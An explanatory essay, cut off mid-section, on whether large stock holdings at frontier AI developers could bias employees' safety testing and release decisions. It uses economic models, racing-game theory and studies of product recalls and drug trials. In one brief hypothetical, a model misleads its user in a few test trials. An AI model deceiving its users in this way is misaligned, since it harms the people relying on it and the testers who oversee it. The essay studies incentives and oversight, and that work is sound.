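# Does the prospect of great wealth from AI affect the quality of safety work?

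## What is at stake for the people who build frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, pay employees in cash and company stock. Some of those employees test the models for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and misuse, and judge when they are fit for release. If an employee finds a problem that delays a release, the stock that employee owns may lose value. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a personal interest could sway a judgement owed to others, whether or not it does. How serious the conflict is depends partly on how much money is involved.

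Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million, with at least 400 early hires holding $100 million or more each. The seven founders hold about $20 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has told a court that his shares in the company are worth roughly $30 billion.

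### What the average leaves out

The $44 million average is based on the IPO price of $83, but the stock soon traded above that price and then below it. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Five days later it closed at $81.91, with a low of $75.61, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price Just Four Days After Record Debut* (Faisal, 2026) puts the company's market value at that low at $999.5 billion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) soon afterwards described the company as having slipped towards $1 trillion.

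Employees' average holding was worth about $43 million at the close on 24 November and about $40 million at the day's low. These figures follow the share price because employees own a number of shares, not a percentage of the company's headline value. Comparing the totals of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion would wrongly suggest that staff had lost a third of their wealth, leaving an average of about $29 million, because the two totals count different numbers of shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which are worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion headline figure corresponds to about 18 billion shares, so it evidently includes stock that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as the shares behind employees' options.

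The stock then recovered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) records a 15.9% rise on 30 November, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives a price of $122.14 on 3 December. At that price, the average would be about $64 million. These figures are rough because they scale the whole $232 billion with the share price and ignore the small sums that employees pay to use their options.

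Even a correct average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because a few very large holdings raise it. Cameron reports outside estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the other 2,500 or so employees, nearly half the workforce, together own no more than $25 billion, about 11% of the total. The median employee would have about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

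Most of the spread in what employees have at stake probably comes from when they were hired. Investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its first staff share sale in May 2025, at $350 billion around the start of 2026 and at $900 billion in its last private round, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Ignoring the new shares issued along the way, stock granted at the $58 billion valuation had multiplied about 26 times by the IPO, while stock granted at $900 billion had less than doubled. Two people who do the same job can therefore have very different amounts of money at stake in the same decision.

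### When paper wealth becomes money

Equity is ownership in a company, and employees usually receive it in one of two forms. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once certain conditions are met. Cameron's figures from Anthropic's registration filing show about 1.8 billion employee options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity pay. An employee with 10,000 options at that average price could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000 at the IPO price.

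Neither form belongs to the employee straight away. Vesting is the schedule on which promised equity becomes the employee's own, and it normally runs for years and stops when the person leaves. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each founder had 2,185,400 options ready to use before the IPO and 639,500 stock units due to vest after it. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, also hold later grants that vest quarterly over several years, so long as they stay.

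Vested stock in a private company is hard to turn into cash because there is no public market for it, and the holder may owe tax on it before they can sell. Companies therefore organise tender offers, in which staff can sell shares to investors or back to the company. According to Wilson, early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $14 billion in private share sales over the five years to June 2026. More than $9 billion of that went to OpenAI employees, through at least eight sales.

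The terms of these sales have become more generous. Fortune (2024) reported that in late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock, with a limit of $10 million per seller. The next large sale, in October 2025, totaled $6.6 billion, at a valuation that Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, reported as $500 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold stock, that OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million per seller, and that about 75 people sold the full amount. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged about $8 million each. Sellers had to have held their stock for at least two years, which excluded recent hires.

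In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from its staff at a valuation of $852 billion, as Rahmoune reported in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026). Press accounts of the sale don't give the number of sellers or a cap on how much each could sell.

Anthropic employees sold less stock in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to buy. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, repeats a possible explanation from The Information, that some staff expected a better price after the IPO. If so, they chose to keep more of their wealth tied to the company than they had to.

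An IPO gives the stock a public price and, in time, an open market, but insiders sign lock-up agreements that bar them from selling for a set period, so that many shares sold at once do not push down the price. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company announces its results for 2026. Across the whole company, MarketWatch counts about 1.6 billion shares released from lock-up by early February 2027, another 1.7 billion just after those results, and further batches over the following year.

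An employee whose stock was worth $10 million at the IPO price could have sold the permitted tenth at that price for $1 million before tax. The remaining $9 million in stock would have fallen to $8.2 million at the low on 24 November and risen to more than $13 million by 3 December.

A person's private stake is what he or she stands to gain or lose, mainly in company stock, if the technology succeeds or comes late. Unsold stock matters more for the quality of safety work than money already in the bank, which does not depend on the next release. Someone who sold $30 million of shares and kept none is rich but has little private stake left, while a colleague with $5 million in locked stock still has a considerable one. Reports of new millionaires conflate wealth with private stake.

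### Who among the safety staff holds stock

None of the published estimates separates safety teams from engineering or sales. But Firoz's *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* implies that only about 200 Anthropic employees own less than $1 million in stock. Unless Anthropic pays its safety staff on very different terms, nearly all of them own more than that.

Nolan writes that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, a network of researchers and policy specialists who worry about catastrophic harm from AI. Early employees hold the largest stakes, so people who joined out of concern about the technology are probably well represented among those with $100 million or more, though some may have moved to other work inside the company. There is less evidence about OpenAI. The roughly 600 people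 who sold shares in October 2025 were long-serving staff, but nobody has published what jobs they did.

Outside evaluators at government institutes, universities and independent organisations do not receive a developer's stock as part of their pay, although they may hope for a job that would include it.

The amounts at stake are large compared with a salary. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, according to Fore in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. For someone with $10 million in stock, a 10% fall in the share price costs $1 million, which is more than a year's base pay at the top of that range. The stock moved by more than 10% on 30 November. One tester's report would not necessarily have such an effect. Most findings never reach investors, and a finding costs a stockholder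 money only if it delays a release and the delay lowers the share price. The connection between work and share price is much more direct for the few people who decide on the release.

### What counts as safety-relevant work

Safety-relevant work is work whose errors can let a dangerous system through. It includes testing, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails), monitoring, security, alignment research (trying to make models pursue what their developers intend) and deciding whether to release a model. The definition depends on the task rather than the job title, so it covers a product manager who shortens the testing period but not a safety team member planning a conference.

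Much of this work leaves room for discretion, and a private stake could affect how people use it. For example, a tester who has to find out whether a new model can help an attacker break into a computer network must choose how hard to probe. Fifty failed attempts and five thousand can both be reported as "no dangerous capability found", and there is no natural stopping point. If she stops early, nobody else may ever learn what further attempts would have shown.

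Ambiguous results are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model misleads its user in three of two hundred trials. The test may be badly worded, the model may be harmlessly confused, or the trials may be the first visible sign of a tendency that will matter more in a stronger model. A competent researcher could defend any of these interpretations, and the one they choose determines whether they report the finding to the people in charge of the release or put it in an appendix.

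Those people then have to approve the release. Testing is over by then, but some doubts nearly always remain. Someone has to weigh those doubts against the consequences of waiting, which may include lost customers, a rival's lead and a lower share price. These consequences are definite and near, while the harm from releasing too early is uncertain, and much of it would fall on people outside the company.

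### Five ways money could matter

"Does the money affect the work?" is really several questions, because money could act on safety-relevant work through at least five separate causes:

- Diverging incentives: a shareholder gains from a successful release but does not pay for most of the damage that a dangerous one would do to outsiders, so even a clear-headed employee may want less caution than the public would.
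- Biased judgement: a person who sincerely means to be careful may weigh the evidence in favour of the conclusion that pays, usually without noticing.
- Performance pressure: so much may depend on doing a task well that anxiety or distraction makes the person worse at it.
- Financial strain: researchers who have no such stock may do worse work because debts, bills or an insecure income take up their attention.
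- The cost of dissent: objecting or resigning can put unvested stock at risk, so people who see a problem may keep quiet, and the prospect of wealth may also change who takes the job in the first place.

The ways that wealth could affect safety work need separate treatment because the same fact can have opposite effects. A large grant of stock would relieve an employee's financial strain but also give them more to lose by dissenting. Honesty is some protection when an employee's incentives diverge from the public interest, since an honest employee can decide to put the public first, but it helps much less against a bias that the employee cannot see.

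Evidence for any of the five would be a difference in the work that would disappear without the money. Much of the evidence offered in public argument does not meet this standard. A rich employee's support for a release is weak evidence, because the same person might have supported it with no stock at all. People who expect AI to go well are more likely to join an AI company and to accept its shares as pay, so optimism and wealth would go together even if neither caused the other. Attitudes are not enough either. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, and Fore quotes one who admitted that he or she would not be happy. Asking this suggests that the company takes the problem seriously, but we cannot tell from the answer how carefully that candidate would read a test result.

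The cleanest test of whether a financial stake affects safety evaluations would be to give equally skilled evaluators the same test records from one model, randomly assign half the evaluators stock in its developer, and compare their verdicts. If the stockholders passed the model more often or stopped probing sooner, the stock would explain the difference.

Pay arrangements create some useful comparisons. Lock-up dates are set in advance, and OpenAI's two-year holding rule let some staff sell stock in October 2025 while others had to wait. An analyst with access to internal records could check whether people rated similar findings as less serious while their own stock was locked than after they had sold it. However, the staff who could sell first had worked there longer and would also be more experienced, and experience changes how people read results.

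Owning stock could instead make someone more careful than a colleague on a plain salary, because a stockholder loses heavily if a bad release leads to lawsuits, a government ban or a collapse in customers' trust. The test is again whether the extra care would disappear if the stock were taken away.

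## How an inventor's incentives can differ from the public's

An employee's incentives can differ from the public's even if the employee is honest and unbiased. The employee's stock gains value if a successful product comes out sooner, but much of the damage from a dangerous product falls on people outside the company, and the company does not pay for it. An employee who thinks only of money therefore weighs a full share of the gain against a small share of the harm. Economists make the same argument about a factory that pollutes a river.

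The argument can fail in several ways. For example, the share price might fall so far after an accident that stockholders become more cautious than anyone else, or an employee who is already rich might not care about becoming richer. A small model makes it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on.

### A model of the release decision

Suppose that a company has a new AI system ready and that testing has left some doubts. An employee holds stock worth *W*. Releasing now, instead of after several more weeks of tests, raises the share price by a fraction *g*. With probability *p*, the early release leads to a harm of size *H* that the extra tests would have prevented, and the share price then falls by a fraction *f*. On money alone, the employee's expected gain from releasing now is

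*W* × *g* − *W* × *p* × *f* = *W* × (*g* − *pf*).

Releasing now pays if *g* is greater than *pf*. The stake multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out, and a person with $100,000 in stock reaches the same answer as a person with $1 billion. The size of the harm is not part of this comparison, so it matters to the stockholder only if a bigger harm causes a bigger fall in the share price.

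Suppose an earlier release would raise the company's share price by 0.1% (*g*) but have a 1% chance (*p*) of causing $100 billion in harm (*H*). Suppose also that the earlier release would bring $0.2 billion in benefits to the public, including shareholders of the company and its rivals. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the public loses $0.8 billion on average. But a stockholder wants to release whenever *f*, the fraction of the share price that the harm would wipe out, is below 10%. Someone with $10 million in stock gains $10,000 from the release. If the harm would cut the share price by 5%, their expected loss is $5,000, so they favor release. If it would halve the price, their expected loss is $50,000, so they would rather wait.

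How far the price would fall depends partly on how much of the damage the company has to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that had to pay the full $100 billion would lose about 10% of its value, which is the stockholder's break-even point. It would pay less if victims could not prove what had caused their losses. But an accident can also drive away customers and bring new regulation, so the price could fall by more than the damages, and *f* may not be small.

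Full liability would not completely align the two sides in this example. At a 10% fall in the share price, the stockholder is indifferent to a release that leaves the public $0.8 billion worse off. This is because a 0.1% rise in the price is worth $1 billion to the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company, but the public as a whole gains only $0.2 billion. The other $0.8 billion is business taken from rivals, whose shareholders lose it.

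Shareholders' losses from a very large harm are also limited, because a share price cannot fall below zero. If the harm were $10 trillion, ten times the value of the company, *f* still could not exceed 100%, so the stockholder would release whenever *p* was below 0.1%. At a probability of 0.05%, the public would face an expected harm of $5 billion in exchange for a $0.2 billion benefit.

### How much of the benefit inventors keep

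The public has usually gained more from innovations than the innovators have, whereas the example assumes that the company gains more from an early release than the public does. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. If that ratio held for an AI release, a gain of $1 billion to shareholders would come with a total benefit of about $45 billion, far more than the $1 billion of expected harm in the example. A stockholder might then be too cautious, since a fall in the share price large enough to stop the release would deprive the public of its benefits.

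A company's incentives differ from the public's when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. A company that kept 2.2% of the benefits and paid for 2.2% of the harm would want the same releases as the public. If the harm were $100 billion, the company's share would be $2.2 billion, equal to a fall of only 0.22% in the stock price of a trillion-dollar company.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average over whole innovations, and the decision here is when to release a system. If a rival is about to offer a similar one, users lose little by waiting a few weeks, while the company may permanently lose many users. The public's share of the benefit from a few weeks' head start is therefore probably much smaller than its share of the benefit from AI as a whole. The argument that incentives diverge is strongest for a release that beats a close competitor and weakest for one that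 offers something nobody else could soon provide, such as a new medical use.

### When the stockholder also cares about other people

Hardly anyone decides on money alone. Suppose the employee would give up $1 to spare the public $100,000 of expected loss. In the worked example, the public's expected loss of $0.8 billion then matters as much to the employee as personally losing $8,000. The table shows the employee's expected financial gain or loss from releasing now, which can be compared with that $8,000.

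| Employee's stake | If the harm would cut the price by 5% | If the harm would cut the price by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | +$500 | −$4,000 |
| $10 million | +$5,000 | −$40,000 |
| $100 million | +$50,000 | −$400,000 |

With a 5% fall, the employees with $1 million and $10 million in stock wait, because their concern for the public outweighs the money. The one with $100 million releases. The decision changes at a stake of $16 million. All three care equally about other people and differ only in how much stock they hold. So the size of the stake affects the decision for everyone except a person who cares only about money.

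If an accident would cut the share price by 50%, the employee has both financial and moral reasons to wait, and a larger stake makes them more cautious. A large enough stake can make them too cautious. Suppose the early release had a public benefit of $2 billion instead of $0.2 billion. The public would then gain $1 billion on average, which this employee would value as much as a personal gain of $10,000. But anyone with more than $2.5 million in stock would still oppose the release, because their expected loss would exceed $10,000. Great wealth can therefore encourage either haste or caution, depending on how far the share price would fall after an accident.

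### Options and early sales

Options change the calculation because they limit the holder's loss. When a share is priced at $100, an option to buy it for $95 is worth $5 if used today. The early release adds 10 cents to the value of each. If the harm follows and the share price halves, the shareholder loses $50, but the option holder does not buy and loses only $5. With a 1% chance of harm, releasing early leaves the shareholder 40 cents worse off on average and the option holder 5 cents better off.

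This difference depends on the price at which the option lets its holder buy the share. At Anthropic's average of $2.91, an option on a $100 share is worth about $97, and its holder loses almost as much as a shareholder in any ordinary fall in the share price. Options granted recently, at close to the current price, encourage risk-taking much more.

Selling early also limits the loss. Someone who sells all their stock in the first year loses nothing on it if a harm comes to light in two years. Most Anthropic staff may sell nearly half of their stock within months of the IPO, and a slow harm, such as criminals using a stolen model much later, would reduce only the value of the stock that staff still held.

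### Whether investors charge for the risk

Shareholders who sell early would still bear the expected cost of harm if investors accounted for the danger in advance. If investors knew about the 1% chance of harm and the 5% fall that would follow, they would mark the stock down by 0.05% as soon as the company released the system. Good safety work would raise the share price by reducing that markdown.

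*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published by Axios in September 2026, quotes analysts who suggest that investors don't take the worst risks from AI into account. Asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma of the ratings company S&P answered "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Some analysts saw talk of danger as good for sales, because companies and governments would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves against AI. If so, evidence that a system is dangerous could raise the value of the company that made it.

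Investors do worry about ordinary failures. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he was far more concerned about operational or security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The investor Paul Kedrosky also reported a fear that warnings of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares.

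These are remarks by a handful of people, and nobody has measured how AI companies' share prices respond to safety findings. But the remarks fit what one would expect. Investors have reason to price in a product failure because they can recover from it by owning other stocks. They have less reason to price in the end of civilisation, which would make every portfolio worthless. Private stakes probably encourage companies to prevent failures that would embarrass them within months, but encourage them much less to prevent rare disasters.

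### Whether another billion matters

The table above treats every dollar as equally valuable to its owner, which is unrealistic. Economists usually assume diminishing utility, meaning that an extra $1,000 is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. A common formula has one parameter, γ (gamma), for how quickly the value of extra money falls as wealth grows. If all of a person's wealth, *W*, is in stock, a small percentage gain adds utility proportional to *W* raised to the power 1 − γ.

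γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as their wealth grows. If γ is 0, a 0.1% rise in the share price matters 100 times as much to an employee who has $1 billion as to a colleague who has $10 million. If γ is 1 (log utility), it matters equally to both. If γ is 2, it matters a hundredth as much to the billionaire, who should then find it much easier to put the public first. Greater wealth therefore gives money more weight in the decision only if γ is below 1, and many economists think it is higher.

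Diminishing utility may not settle the matter, though. The formula describes the pleasure of spending money on oneself, and few people spend $1 billion that way. People may want a fortune for status or influence, or to give it away. A donor who plans to pay for vaccines can do about a hundred times as much good with $100 million as with $1 million, so the value of extra money hardly diminishes. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their stock is admirable, but it may also mean that another billion dollars still matters to them.

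Diminishing utility also affects how much risk of death a person should accept for growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He estimates that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. In his model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

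As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and γ determines how fast this relative value rises. If γ is 1, it rises so slowly that society should continue with AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, then with either value of γ, society should not start.

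Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than others to take such gambles. In his formula with γ set to 2, a person whose consumption is ten times the average values a year of life at 69 times their annual consumption. They would accept 10% growth only if the yearly risk were below about 0.15%. On this view, wealthy founders ought to be among the most cautious people in the industry.

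Inventors may not be typical, however. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse, which would mean a low γ, the measure of risk aversion. They may also hope for something other than money. Jones calculates that, with γ at 2, the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI halved the ordinary death rate as well as speeding up growth. Longer life may appeal most to people who can already buy everything else. An inventor who takes a large risk for that reason has a private motive, but taking away the inventor's stock would not change it.

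### When the inventor would die too

AI developers and their families would die in a catastrophe, as people often point out. That is a good reason to expect the developers to avoid large risks, but it is much less reassuring about small ones.

In Jones's model, the number of people alive doesn't affect the right decision, because everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk. An inventor with a large stake gets far more of the gain than others but runs the same risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million for a whole life. The employee with $10 million in stock gains $10,000 from the early release, so would accept up to a 0.1% risk of death if they considered only money and their own survival.

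Suppose the release carries a one-in-100,000 risk of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs the employee $100, a hundredth of the gain. For about 340 million Americans together, the cost is $34 billion. If the public benefit is $0.2 billion, Americans as a group should refuse any risk greater than about one in 17 million. A rich employee probably values his or her own life at more than $10 million, but even at $100 million, the employee would accept a risk of up to one in 10,000. That is about 1,700 times the public's limit, even though both the employee and the public want to survive.

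The arithmetic leaves out the employee's concern for family, friends and everyone else, which for many people would matter more than the money. But it explains why someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still do too little to prevent it. Jones finds that in most of his scenarios, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it places no value on future generations. No private company has a financial reason to spend that much, because most of the benefit would go to people who don't own its stock.

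### Racing against other inventors

Competition can also lead inventors to take large risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

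A success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster therefore affects all the teams equally, including the winner that caused it. When one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when *e* is 1.

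If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, the top of the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost of the cut is the added chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is the same small amount divided by *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

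*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. Letting the two fully hostile teams see each other's capabilities makes things worse, raising the chance from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

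Company stock probably increases enmity in this sense. An employee paid in one developer's shares gets rich if that developer wins and may lose a fortune if another does, while an investor with equal holdings in every developer has little reason to care which one wins. But the employee might also want to win for national security or because they believe the rivals are reckless, so some of the racing would continue even if nobody owned stock.

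A larger potential catastrophe may not slow the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players, where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both. The player who goes first gets the prize minus the expected loss from a catastrophe, and the player who goes second gets almost nothing minus the same expected loss. The loss cancels out when a player compares the two, leaving only the prize. Under a range of conditions that Tan calls the "suicide region", both players deploy although each expects to lose by it. The range widens as the potential catastrophe gets bigger.

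This assumes that the rival will keep racing whatever the other player does. If one player's restraint would lead the other to stop, waiting reduces the risk, and the loss from ruin no longer cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms can stop advancing at any time and keep profiting from what they have already built, but a disaster ends all profits for both. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop in time to avoid the worst outcome. The last firm stops no later than when the percentage gain in profits from advancing further no longer exceeds the added risk of losing them all.

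However, each firm has to learn quickly when the other stops. If the news is slow enough, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms detect a stop only after a delay and also have little trust in each other's rationality, disaster is the only outcome. Fudenberg and Koh open with a public exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their remarks fit the model well, though the people running these companies may have other reasons to prefer a pause that nobody expects.

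Even the best outcome for the firms in this model may not be good for the public. The stopping rule compares a percentage gain in profit with the probability of losing all profit, which is the stake model with *f* at 100%. It leaves out deaths outside the two firms. Coordination would keep the owners from ruining each other, but it would protect everyone else only to the extent that their interests match the owners'.

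### Chief executives' stock options and product recalls

No one has tested these arguments by comparing how people with different stakes handle AI releases. The closest evidence comes from other regulated industries. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) examined whether companies had more product safety problems when stock options made up more of the chief executive's pay.

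*Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) describes a study that followed 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. The companies made either consumer staples, such as food and personal care products, or medical products, two sectors that accounted for over 85% of the FDA's recalls. The researchers counted the two more serious classes of recall, for products that could cause death or serious harm and for those that could cause temporary or reversible harm. They then compared the share of each executive's pay that came from options, averaged over two years, with recalls in the following year.

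Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a 35% increase in the probability of a recall when the option share rises from 25% to 75%. If this is a relative increase, as seems likely, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would have a 13.5% chance instead.

The link was weaker for long-serving executives, and founders were "more or less immune", as Adam Wowak put it in *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015). He suggested that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Morgenson gives another possible reason, that founders generally own a lot of shares and so lose heavily when the price falls. That would fit the stake model, in which the holder's incentives depend on how much of a loss they bear.

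The study does not prove that options caused the recalls. It measured pay before the recalls, so the recalls could not have led to the pay, but a third factor could have led to both. For example, a board that wants rapid expansion might both grant more options and approve riskier products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

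The results support a narrower worry about AI companies than headlines about employee wealth suggest. They concern chief executives, who can change how a whole company works, and are weak evidence about an individual tester. They also concern options, whereas much of the wealth at AI companies is in shares, stock units or old options that behave like shares. The researchers did not examine restricted stock, and Gilroy reports Wowak's view that it arguably gives executives a more balanced view of gains and losses. The effect was close to zero for founders who still run their companies, as Anthropic's do.

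### Small drug companies and weak candidates

People lose more than stock when a project stops. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied decisions to advance cancer drugs from Phase I trials, which are small and mainly test safety, to Phase II trials, which are larger and also test whether the drug works. These decisions resemble the decision to release an AI system in that the results are often hard to interpret and reasonable people disagree about them.

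Researchers compared 139 drug candidates from established companies with 96 from early-stage companies, which typically had only one or two drugs in development. They predicted that the small companies would advance weaker drugs. If a small company abandons its main drug, its managers may lose the company and expertise that is useful only there, while managers at a large company can move on to another candidate.

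| | Established companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Of those, moved on to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The last row covers the drugs that reached Phase II within two years. The FDA eventually approved 28.6% of those from established companies and 8.5% of those from early-stage companies. Early-stage companies with more than $30 million in cash had the worst record, with only one of their 31 Phase II drugs going on to Phase III. Companies with less cash would have had to persuade outside investors to pay for a trial, which probably stopped some of the weaker projects. The difference in tumour response is less certain than the other results, since it was 4.4 percentage points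 and not statistically significant in a simple comparison of trials that began within two years.

Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that small companies had good reasons to gamble, such as more original drugs or larger target markets. Allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the result, and the few drugs that small companies brought to market earned less than those of established companies. Small companies may instead be worse at choosing drugs or running trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found some evidence that drugs are more likely to complete Phase II if the company has considerable experience with that type of treatment. Inexperience does not obviously explain why the companies with the most cash did worst, but those companies may have differed in other ways.

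Even if the managers' interests are the right explanation, their conflict was with shareholders, who would have been better off if the company had dropped its weak drugs. Giving managers more stock might therefore have improved their decisions. At an AI company, the concern is that shareholders gain from a release while outsiders bear the risk, and giving managers more stock would make that conflict worse. The study is better evidence that people find it hard to stop the one project their position depends on, a problem both situations share. An AI developer whose revenue comes from a single family of models looks more like the small drug company than the large one.

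The figures also cannot show which managers knew that their drug was weak and which believed in it. Guedj and Scharfstein allow for both explanations, since their measure of a manager's private benefit could equally represent over-optimism.

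## How a financial interest biases honest judgement

As with the drug company managers, outsiders often can't tell whether an AI employee who recommended a release that went badly knew of the danger or sincerely believed the model was safe.

Suppose a tester owns $10 million of the developer's stock, and a new model has given some help to a person trying to make a pathogen. She could lie for money and report that the model gave no help. She could report the help accurately but still argue for release because the money matters more to her than the extra safety, which is the deliberate trade-off that the stake model describes. Or she could read the transcripts and sincerely but wrongly conclude that a search engine would have been just as useful, a mistake she would not have made if she had owned no stock.

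Psychologists call the biased judgement in that last case motivated reasoning. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their account of it "moral seduction", because professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

An inspector can catch a lie by comparing the report with the records, and heavy legal liability can discourage people from knowingly trading safety for money. Neither does much about a tester whose financial interest has biased her judgement but who believes she is already being careful.

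### How people reach the convenient answer

Motivated reasoning requires some ambiguity. Hardly anyone could believe that a model had failed a task it plainly completed. But when the evidence is unclear, a preference for one conclusion can affect how long people search, how carefully they check what they find and which method they trust.

People usually stop looking for evidence when they feel they have enough, and they feel this sooner when the evidence is welcome. A tester who hopes that a model is safe may stop after one day of finding nothing alarming. If she had found something alarming, she might have spent another day looking for a fault in the test.

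Uneven checking can bias a report even if every check is correct. Suppose a team runs 200 tests, half of which should reveal a problem, and each test has a 10% error rate. The team gets about ten false alarms and ten false reassurances. It rechecks all the alarming results and removes the false alarms, but it does not recheck the reassuring results. The report now contains about half as many errors, and all of them make the model look safer than it is.

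A preference has even more scope to influence the result through the choice of method. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at the company's limit, so that any one reasonable method of measuring it has a 50% chance of putting the model below the limit. If the team tries four independent methods, there is a 94% chance that at least one will put the model below the limit. Real methods aren't fully independent, which lowers the figure. But the team can still reach the favourable answer without cheating if its members find the objections to the other methods a little more persuasive.

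### Experiments that assign people to a side

People who are optimistic about a company are more likely to buy its stock, so experimenters assign financial interests at random instead of comparing owners with non-owners.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. In each pair of participants, one played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both received the same case file. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Nobody therefore had a reason to exaggerate, yet the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

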